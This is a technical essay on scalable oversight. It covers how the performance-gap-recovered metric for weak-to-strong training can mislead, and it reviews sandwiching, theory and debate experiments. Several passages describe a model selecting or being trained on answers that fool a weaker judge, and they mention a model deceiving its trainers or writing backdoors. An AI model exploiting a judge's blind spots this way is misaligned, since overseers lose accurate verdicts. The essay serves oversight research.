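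A fair comparison therefore gives the ceiling model every advantage the student had, apart from the labels. Burns and colleagues found that students predicted people's preferences better after an extra round of training on unlabeled chat transcripts. The extra round also helped models trained on true labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It is less clear whether one comparison in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was fair. In their experiment, AI agents searched for better ways to train the student. One of the reported methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the predictions of 16 separately trained students. Combining models usually raises accuracy by itself, and the researchers do not specify in their post whether they also combined 16 ceiling models. If they used only one, part of the 0.93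 comes from combining models rather than from making better use of weak labels.

Burns and colleagues write that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment with the agents, describes a PGR of 1 as the best performance the strong model could deliver, but a caption describes it as matching a model trained on true labels. Only the caption's description is safe to rely on, because the ceiling can be lower or higher than what the model knew.

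The ceiling is too low whenever a different training procedure would have got better performance from the model, as with the simple classifier that scored 72%. It is too high if training on the true labels taught the model something new. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the models trained for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles, which may well have made them better at chess. The ceiling would then include skill that the large model gained from this training, and a student with a PGR below 1 may already be using all the skill that the large model started with. This matters because weak-to-strong training is supposed to draw out knowledge the model already has, without the supervisor having to supply it.

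EleutherAI tried several changes to the training procedure, but none consistently improved on the plain version. The group suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything its strong model "knows" about the tasks. Many of its students still scored below the ceiling, which is consistent with this suggestion if the ceiling model learned something new from the true labels. But the changes may have been poor ones, and no independent measure of a model's knowledge exists to show which explanation is right.

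### Small gaps and noisy scores

PGR is least reliable when the weak supervisor and the ceiling model have similar scores. With a supervisor at 68% and a ceiling at 70%, a student at 69.5% has a PGR of 0.75. If the student's score is uncertain by one point either way, its PGR could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25. Even a one-point uncertainty is optimistic, because at around 70% accuracy, researchers need about 8,000 test questions for a 95% confidence interval that narrow.

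The other two scores are uncertain as well. If each of the three has an independent standard error of s points, the standard error of PGR is approximately

(s / gap) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

where the gap is the ceiling minus the weak score. For PGR between 0 and 1, the square root lies between about 1.2 and 1.4. A standard error of one point therefore becomes 0.06 or 0.07 when the gap is 20 points, and 0.6 or 0.7 when it is two points. (For gaps as small as two points the approximation itself is poor, because chance could shrink the measured gap to almost nothing.) The true uncertainty is often somewhat smaller, because the three models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together.

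Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, estimated this uncertainty for a similar ratio. They ran each experiment five times with different training examples. They then resampled the test questions and the five runs 100,000 times, recalculating the ratio each time and using the same questions for every model within a sample. On 1,588 school science questions, the ratio was 0.96, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.10. On 427 trivia questions, it was 0.72, plus or minus 0.93, an interval that includes both recovering the whole gap and recovering none of it.

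Small gaps also distort averages over several tasks. Suppose nine of ten tasks have a PGR of 0.5, and on the tenth the gap is one point and the student falls four points below its supervisor. The tenth task's PGR is −4, which lowers the mean to 0.05 but leaves the median at 0.5. Burns and colleagues used the median for their language tasks. EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because all three models were nearly perfect on them, so there was no gap to recover. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial. These choices are sensible, but they mean that published PGRs mostly describe tasks on which the larger model has a clear advantage.

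### Values below 0 and above 1

PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a student on school mathematics answers without any working. The supervisor scored 14.6%, the ceiling model 30.93% and the student 13.64%, so PGR was −0.06. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model had been two points instead of sixteen, the same loss of about one point would have given a PGR of about −0.5, so the size of a negative value is hard to interpret without the scores.

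A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling model. When Shi and colleagues trained on worked solutions selected by their own method, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the ceiling model 80.36% and the student 81.5%. PGR was therefore 6.7/5.56, or 120.5%. The student's lead over the ceiling model was about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones.

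The student and the ceiling model also learned from different material. The method keeps the problems on which the weak supervisor gives consistent answers, trains the strong model on them, and has the trained model solve the remaining problems. The final student learns from both sets of solutions, all written by language models, while the ceiling model learned from the benchmark's reference solutions. Solutions written by a model may be easier for another model to learn from, even if more of them are wrong, in which case the ceiling model's performance was not an upper limit for the student.

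To check the role of chance on a harder set of problems, Shi and colleagues tested first on 500 questions and then on 5,000. The gap was 8.2 points, so a single question on the smaller test changed PGR by 2.4 percentage points. On the larger test, one student's PGR fell from 119.5% to 98.5%. Of the 13 variants, seven had a PGR above 100% on the smaller test, but only three did on the larger one.

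They attribute the lower values to the weak supervisor's lower score on the larger test. But for the student whose value fell 21 percentage points to 98.5%, that explains only about 4 points of the drop. The rest came from the student scoring about a point lower and the ceiling model scoring half a point higher. The three variants that stayed above 100% may have a real advantage over the ceiling model, though with 13 variants some will do well by luck.

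### When the oracle is wrong

Random mistakes in the test's answer key do little harm to PGR. Suppose the true scores on a set of yes-or-no questions are 60%, 70% and 80%, and the answer key is wrong on a random 10% of the questions. Each model loses credit on some questions it got right and gains credit on some it got wrong, so the measured scores become 58%, 66% and 74%. PGR is 8/16, which is still 0.5, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16, so the estimate is less certain.

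Random mistakes in the training labels, by contrast, can make the ceiling model worse, which raises PGR, although with enough data a model can learn to ignore many of them. Hase and colleagues simulated such mistakes when comparing models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often. Once 20% of the hard labels and 10% of the easy labels were wrong, the model trained on easy questions did better on a hard test than the model trained on hard questions, which was supposed to be its upper limit. They cite an estimate that experts correctly answer at most 72% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so an error rate of 20% is plausible for difficult material.

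Systematic mistakes in the answer key distort PGR the most, because the ceiling model can learn them and repeat them on the test. Suppose the key has ten systematic mistakes in 100 yes-or-no questions. The ceiling model is right on 75 of the other 90 questions and repeats all ten mistakes, so it scores 85 by the key but has only 75 true answers. The student is also right on 75 of the 90 but gives the true answer on the remaining ten, so it scores 75 by the key and has 85 true answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60 either way, PGR is 15/25, or 0.6, by the key and 25/15, or 1.67, by the truth. The student did better than the ceiling model but appears to have recovered only 60% of the gap. Researchers who adjusted their method to raise this PGR would be training the student to make the key's mistakes.

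### What an average leaves out

PGR normally counts every test question equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose three models review 1,000 changes to a program, ten of which contain a backdoor. The weak supervisor judges 600 changes correctly and the ceiling model all 1,000. The student judges 990 correctly but approves all ten changes that contain a backdoor. Its PGR is 390/400, or 0.975. If the weak supervisor caught any of the ten, the student is worse than its supervisor at finding backdoors, the most important part of the job. Burns and colleagues warn that strong benchmark performance alone will not justify the trust that high-stakes uses require.

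Averages also hide which questions a model gets right. If a student and a ceiling model both score 80%, the PGR is 1, but if they fail on different questions, they disagree on 40% of the test. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes the same problem in attempts to correct the scores of contaminated models, which score too high on a benchmark because they saw its questions during training. If a correction leaves scores too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average gap from a clean model's scores is zero, yet "not a single question is restored". The paper proposes averaging the absolute difference on each question instead. For PGR, the simplest equivalent is to report how often the student and the ceiling model give different answers.

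### Ratios with other floors and ceilings

In some of the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model before training. PGR doesn't reflect this loss because its formula leaves out the untrained model's score. If the supervisor scores 40%, the untrained strong model 55%, the student 50% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 0.2, even though training lowered the strong model's score by 5 percentage points.

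Hase and colleagues avoid this by using the untrained strong model as the floor. Their ratio, supervision gap recovered, measures the share of the benefit of training on hard questions that a model gets by training on easy ones instead. They chose this floor because in their experiments an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one. In the chess-like example, the same floor would give −5/35, or −0.14.

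*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses a third ratio, which it calls the fraction of headroom closed, to compare progress on skills that start at different levels. This ratio is a model's gain divided by the distance from its starting score to a perfect one. The table applies all three ratios to a single case where the weak supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model 65%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. For the second ratio, the ceiling model is one trained on hard questions.

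| Ratio | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered | Weak supervisor, 60% | Strong model trained on the oracle's labels, 80% | 0.50 |
| Supervision gap recovered | Untrained strong model, 65% | Strong model trained on hard questions, 80% | 0.33 |
| Headroom closed | Untrained strong model, 65% | Perfect score, 100% | 0.14 |

None of these floors is right for every purpose. An untrained model may score badly only because it does not answer in the expected way. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model Hase and colleagues used scored 4.8% without examples and 56.2% after seeing eight worked solutions. With 4.8% as the floor, a method can get a high ratio largely by getting the model to attempt the task properly. Using a perfect score as the ceiling avoids another training run, and that ceiling can't be too low, but errors the model would make with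 any labels then lower the ratio as if the supervision had caused them.

A developer who has a small number of true labels must also decide whether to use the weak supervisor at all. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical analysis, proposes the outperforming ratio for this decision. The ratio takes the excess error of a copy of the strong model trained directly on the few true labels and divides it by the student's excess error. Excess error is the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. For example, if the lowest possible error is zero, and the copy is wrong on 28% of questions and the student on 30%, the ratio is 0.93. Any value below 1 means that the developer would have done better without the weak supervisor, even if the student's PGR looks good.

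### What to report beside the ratio

The three raw scores are the most important addition, since readers can calculate PGR from them but can't recover them from PGR. They also let readers find mistakes. For example, Shi and colleagues report a PGR of −31.8% for one experiment on the harder mathematics problems, but the scores printed above it, 14.6%, 30.93% and 11.4%, give −19.6%. The first two scores are identical to those printed for the easier problems, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong rows.

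Researchers should report the uncertainty of each score and of the ratio, along with the number of test questions and training runs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues helpfully show error bars on the PGRs of their baseline methods. Error bars that reflect only differences between training runs would omit the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions, so researchers should specify which sources of variation they included.

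Papers that report PGR should also name the metric they computed it from. Replacing accuracy with the error rate makes no difference, because 40%, 30% and 20% wrong give the same PGR as 60%, 70% and 80% right, but other changes of metric do matter. EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A student that ranks every example correctly but sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place has a perfect AUC and can still have poor accuracy. Its PGR might be 1 by AUC and 0.5 by accuracy. AUC is more useful if people will use the model to decide which programs to inspect first, and accuracy is more useful if the model will approve programs by itself.

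For the ceiling, readers need to know how many labels the model learned from, where those labels came from, how long it trained, and whether the researchers tuned it as carefully as the student. The untrained strong model's score is also worth including because it requires no training and shows whether the weak supervisor improved that model or made it worse.

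## What weak-to-strong experiments have recovered

Sandwiching experiments are slow and expensive because they need people. Burns and colleagues replaced the weak human with a small language model, so researchers can repeat the experiment quickly, on any task with an answer key and with any two models, including cheap ones. They can also gradually widen the gap between supervisor and student and measure how the result changes, which matters because the gap in the target domain may be very wide. But a small model may not make the same mistakes as a person.

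The small model gets no help with its judgements, unlike the participants in a sandwiching experiment, so any improvement has to come from how the student learns from its labels. Burns and colleagues thought the student could do better than the labels because a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

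### The 2023 experiments

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested pairs of these models on three kinds of task.

The 22 language datasets covered subjects such as science, common sense and the mood of a text. Burns and colleagues turned each one into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and balanced them so that guessing would score 50%. The supervisor trained on half of the data and labelled the other half for the student, giving a probability of "yes" for each question. In the chess task, the model received the moves so far and had to find the best next move. The third task used the training data for ChatGPT's reward models, and the model had to predict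 which of two answers a person had preferred.

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, even with plain training on the weak labels. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with both supervisor size and student size. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger chess students recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor. On the preference data, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for models of similar size.

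These numbers are three years old, and later work has reported much higher ones for other methods, including those found by Anthropic's automated researchers. The differences between tasks are more informative than the numbers. The result was worst on preference data, which is what developers train assistants on, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. The chess results are also concerning, because the method got worse as the gap between the weak and strong models widened.

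### Three ways to recover more

Plain training penalises the student for every departure from the weak labels, including the departures where the student is right. The auxiliary confidence loss reduces this penalty. (A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small.) For each batch of examples, it works as follows:

1. The student gives its own probability of "yes" for every example.
2. The training program turns these probabilities into firm answers. The half of the batch with the highest probabilities becomes "yes" and the other half "no".
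3. The program mixes each firm answer with the supervisor's label to get a new target.
4. It adjusts the student towards that target.

The weight on the student's own answers starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% chance of "yes" and the student gives 20%, which puts the student's answer in the "no" half of the batch, so it is counted as 0%. Training on the supervisor's labels alone would pull the student up to 70%. With a weight of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0%, or 17.5%, which still favors "no".

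With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. A clear weakness is that the method relies on the student's own predictions. It made small students slightly worse, and on some datasets it had little effect or did harm, for example where larger models did worse even with true labels. It also uses the fact that half of the answers are "yes". This hardly mattered for most datasets but made a significant difference in a few settings, and it is only practical when there are few possible answers. A reviewer looking for rare backdoors would not know in advance how many programs contain one.

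Bootstrapping was the method that helped on chess. Burns and colleagues had the smallest model teach the largest through two models of intermediate size. The smallest model labelled 50,000 puzzles to train the next one up, which then labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the one after that. This makes sense for chess because plain training worked well across small gaps between teacher and student and badly across large ones. The largest students gained the most. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the preference data. Plain training had not become less effective across large gaps on those tasks, so there was less reason to use intermediate models.

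For the preference data, Burns and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, the extra round of training on chat transcripts mentioned earlier. The student learned to predict the text of all the answers, good and bad, without seeing which ones people had preferred. This was meant to make the qualities of a chat answer more prominent in the model's internal activity before it was trained on the weak labels. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because some of the answers came from humans or stronger models and could have given the student information its supervisor lacked.

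Many other ideas failed, including stronger regularisation, which discourages large changes to the model, and having the student rephrase the questions and answer them consistently. Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

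The results for the confidence loss were less convincing. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's tests of the average and the typical improvement were not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). If the loss were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, it would help on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time, so it may well help a little on most datasets and hurt by a larger amount on a few. EleutherAI also estimated that models of this size fall in the range where Burns and colleagues had seen little effect. The replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the jump to 80%.

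EleutherAI had the strong student model relabel its training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not consistently help. On many datasets, simple classifiers that take the strong model's internal activity as input did worse than plain training, whether EleutherAI used them to make the predictions, correct the labels or remove suspicious ones.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

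One reason a student can outperform its supervisor is that the supervisor's mistakes can be hard to learn. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a random 20% of questions. The student cannot learn a rule for which labels are wrong, so it learns the pattern in the other 80%. If the supervisor instead marks every long answer as correct, the student can easily learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues confirmed that the type of mistake matters by giving students artificial labels with equal accuracy but different errors.

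Real supervisors fall in between. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must repeat at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though they had more capacity to copy. But they could still learn the mistakes with enough training. On the preference data, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

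The other reason is that the strong model may already represent the right concept. Burns and colleagues tested this with the simple classifier described earlier, which is trained on true labels to predict the answer from a model's internal activity. It was right 72% of the time on the original model. After the model was trained on weak labels, a new classifier of the same kind was right 78% of the time, clearly better than the model's own answers. So training on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to find inside the model, even though the model's outputs still repeated some of the flaws. However, the classifier needed true labels to find that answer.

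EleutherAI combines the two reasons by comparing the student to someone who weighs evidence against prior beliefs. The supervisor's habits produced the weak labels, so the labels fit those habits better than they fit the truth. But pretraining has made the true concept a much more natural guess for the student, and a limited number of labels can't overcome that. On this view, unlimited training should eventually make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly.

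### What the theory guarantees

A student can also beat its teacher if it is simply unable to copy some of the teacher's mistakes, however long it trains. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for this case. They considered tasks where the model predicts a number, and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. They called the average squared difference between student and teacher the misfit. Under their assumptions,

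student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the amount the student disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof represents each function the student could learn as a point in a region. The region is convex, which means that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it. The teacher is a point outside the region, and training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the truth lies in the region, the lines from the student to the truth and from the student to the teacher meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the bound.

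The region is convex when training changes only the model's last, linear layer, but not generally when it changes the whole network. The bound also assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and has unlimited weakly labelled data. Charikar and colleagues proved a second version that relaxes these two conditions but adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using other measures of disagreement.

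Charikar and colleagues tested the idea by predicting properties of molecules. They trained a large pretrained chemistry model on the labels of each of several smaller ones, and its gain over each teacher roughly matched the misfit. On one dataset, they compared eight such students, and the one with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and its misfit was the most accurate. That difference is also the simple upper bound on a student's error, but it was too low for all eight students. For the most accurate one, the bound was 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07.

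Anyone can measure misfit without an oracle, but it doesn't distinguish a student that corrects its teacher's mistakes from one that makes new ones. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the one with the better representation taught the other, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. In another experiment, they gave both models little pretraining data, and the smaller model learned the better representation. The larger one did worse as its student. Which model counts as "strong" therefore depends on what it has learned, and size is not a reliable guide.

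In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe two possible worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students. Only the truth differs, and the students cannot represent it exactly in either world. Unlabelled data therefore cannot show which world one is in, however much of it there is. One of the supervisors has a misfit of 1 with its student in both worlds. In the first world, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training made things worse. In the second, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training helped.

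For the same reason, a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how well it teaches. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. Their results hold for students that learn linearly, which excludes full fine-tuning of a language model. They also show that a limited set of true labels can supply the missing information. This is encouraging only for tasks where experts can check at least a few cases, even if checking is very expensive.

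### Correcting labels and covering new cases

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gains in classification by looking at similar examples. Their teacher was a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this rule by correcting its wrong labels and by labelling the reviews it leaves unlabelled.

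The rule gives a positive label to a negative review that begins "It is incredible that anyone paid to see this". But it would correctly label some of the many paraphrases that use other words. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting those paraphrases wrong, so copying it would lower the student's overall agreement with the rule's labels. The same reasoning applies to unlabelled reviews, as long as enough of their paraphrases are labelled correctly.

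The explanation requires robustness and expansion. Robustness means that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. Expansion roughly means that the wrongly labelled or unlabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A student that only counts words might not be robust, because it can reproduce the rule perfectly by learning two words. Lang and colleagues used a student that starts from a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning, which paraphrases tend to share.

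The results were mixed. The table gives error rates, and for the student it gives the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, on reviews it labels | 11% | 33% |
| Student, on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student, on reviews the rule leaves unlabelled | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The theory predicted it, because measured expansion was much higher for the negative reviews (0.85 against 0.50) and the calculated bound implied an improvement only for them. On the unlabelled reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes. These results come from a single dataset with a very simple teacher. The measurement also used the true labels to separate correctly labelled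 reviews from wrongly labelled ones, so nobody could repeat it in a domain without an oracle.

Some gains do not require a more capable student. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses a simple model that fits a linear function to random transformations of its inputs. If most of the teacher's error is variance, meaning error that comes from the particular sample the teacher was trained on, a suitable student can smooth it out and improve faster than the teacher as data grow. However, the mistakes that worry people about human supervisors are mostly systematic, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident.

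### When the gains vanish

If the student must already have the right concept, the gains should depend on its pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supervised each checkpoint on predicting which answers are more helpful or less harmful. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and the benefit then levelled off.

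The researchers describe this as a phase transition, but part of it is unsurprising, because a model at the start of pretraining is not yet strong, however many parameters it has. In the simplified mathematical model that accompanies the experiments, a student without pretraining does worse than its supervisor even when it learns from true labels. The researchers also found that the gains tracked how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity more closely than they tracked the model's skill at predicting text. The student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, so the gains were bound to be related to that classifier's accuracy. Still, the result fits the explanation that weak labels draw on a concept the model has already formed, and it gives little reason to expect gains on concepts the model did not form during pretraining.

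The training objective sets another limit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in classification, a student's improvement over its supervisor cannot exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, so a student that fits its supervisor's labels too closely loses room to improve on them. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training.

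The same paper gives a similar result for calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. The closer a student's predictions are to its supervisor's, the closer their calibration errors must be. On yes-or-no questions, if the average KL divergence between their predictions is 0.01, their calibration errors can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will therefore also be overconfident. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models, students with better supervisors were more accurate, but their calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisors got larger. Larger students also tended to be less well calibrated. This matters if people plan to check only the cases where the student is unsure, because they will check the wrong cases if it is badly calibrated. PGR computed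 from accuracy does not detect poor calibration.

The gains can also disappear when the data distribution shifts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain training under such shifts often leaves the student worse than its supervisors.

### Alignment technique or elicitation result

Burns and colleagues think weak-to-strong training could be one part of alignment. They imagine using it on the first models that can automate alignment research, which would then work out how to align far more capable models. Weak supervisors would train such a model to judge whether a statement is true or whether a program contains a backdoor. Developers could consult these judgements directly or, ideally, use them as a reward for training other models.

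The experiments show only that flawed labels can elicit an ability that a model already has. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the model with just five correctly labelled examples instead of fine-tuning it. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Familiarity with the tasks can't fully explain the high PGRs, though it may be the main reason, since the models had probably met the tasks in some form during pretraining. The students in the image experiment described earlier had never seen a label in pretraining, and they still recovered about half of the gap. The confidence loss also generally did better than prompting with weakly labelled examples.

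A model that learns from weak labels to recognise backdoors might still write them. Burns and colleagues list several further assumptions needed to get from good judgement to good behaviour. The base model must not already have goals of its own that lead it to deceive its trainers. It must have a concept such as honesty in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. The judgements must also stay reliable when another model is trained extensively to satisfy them, unless a little training is enough. Burns and colleagues do not think these assumptions are necessarily true by default, and they describe their methods as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

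The more ambitious view has some support, because much of the difficulty in supervising capable models comes from missing judgement. If people had a reliable detector for backdoors, they could reject bad programs whatever the model that wrote them was trying to do, and elicitation would be a large part of alignment. But this argument depends on eliciting judgement reliably. On preference data, the task closest to how developers train assistants, plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap, even though the models had read an enormous amount of text about what people like.

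EleutherAI concludes more cautiously that weak-to-strong generalization is not a complete solution to scalable oversight. Even if a student generalizes as its developers hoped, somebody has to verify that it did, which takes a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The evidence so far favours calling weak-to-strong generalization an elicitation result. In their experiments on preference data, Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train an assistant with it.

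## Accurate verdicts and well-trained models are different outcomes

Burns and colleagues stopped at the reward model, and most tests of oversight methods stop at a similar point. Researchers give a judge a fixed set of questions or answers and count how many verdicts agree with the oracle, as Bowman and colleagues did in their sandwiching experiment. A developer who plans to train a model on the verdicts also needs to know how well the trained model does the task, and whether the verdicts are still accurate once the model has learned which answers the judge favors. Researchers can use an oracle to measure all three outcomes, but a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

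Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. A model attempts 100 questions. It can solve 50 of them and always fails the other 50, so the judge approves 50 answers and judges 90 of the 100 correctly. Now the model writes ten versions of every answer and submits one that the judge approves, if there is one. If the judge's mistakes on different versions are independent, it will approve at least one of ten wrong versions 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The judge then approves about 83 of the 100 submitted answers. It is right on only 35% of the questions that the model cannot solve, and its overall accuracy falls to 67%, although the model still solves 50 questions.

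The same judge can be very useful on other questions. If half of the model's attempts at every question are right, submitting one the judge approves raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 90%. The judge is equally accurate on ordinary answers in both cases, but here the model has right answers to submit.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tried this kind of selection in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, scored them. On programming problems, picking the higher-scoring solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. On a set of grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When a critic commented on each solution before the judge scored it, the loss on the programming problems disappeared. The experiment covered only 28 questions in three subjects.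 Unlike selection, training can teach a model a trick that fools the judge on every question.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models, with each debater rewarded for winning. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth. Most experiments since then have involved no training. Researchers instead tell each debater which answer to defend, let a judge read the exchange, and compare the judge's choice with an answer key.

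Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the claims of a model that knows more than the person does and may be arguing for something false.

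The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each argument came with up to three quotations, and judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose. They did best with the quotations alone, and adding the arguments gave no clear benefit, possibly because the writers had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes, but this did not help either.

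Michael and colleagues made two important changes. Their judges never saw the story, only the arguments and short, software-verified quotations. The debaters were also much better, since most of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right ten percentage points more often after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the project. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

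*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did report a benefit from debate between language models. On each turn, the debater wrote 16 arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the three experiments for which the paper reports exact figures. All three used difficult QuALITY questions with two possible answers.

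| Judges and debaters | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with brief access to the story, human writers (2022) | 74.8 | – | 72.2 |
| People without the story, human debaters (2023) | – | 74 | 84 |
| People without the story, model debaters (2024) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language model without the story, model debaters (2024) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate may have helped in the later experiments mainly because it gave judges passages that they could not look up. Judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, and the 74.8% figure also includes the help of selected quotations. Khan and colleagues further supported this explanation by varying what model judges could read. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. A judge who cannot consult the story has no defence against a debater who invents a different plot. Khan and colleagues expect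 useful forms of debate to need some evidence that the judge can trust.

They also measured how judges' accuracy changed as the arguments became more persuasive, which is a step towards testing verdicts under optimisation. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the advantage of defending the right answer grew, but less accurate as consultants did, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers most. The errors in Michael and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might find. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often.

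Khan and colleagues report that debate recovered about 60% of the performance gap between a judge who guesses from the question and a judge who reads the whole story. Weak-to-strong training uses a similar formula, performance gap recovered (PGR), to score a trained student. The 60% isn't comparable with a student's PGR, because no model was trained on the judges' verdicts.

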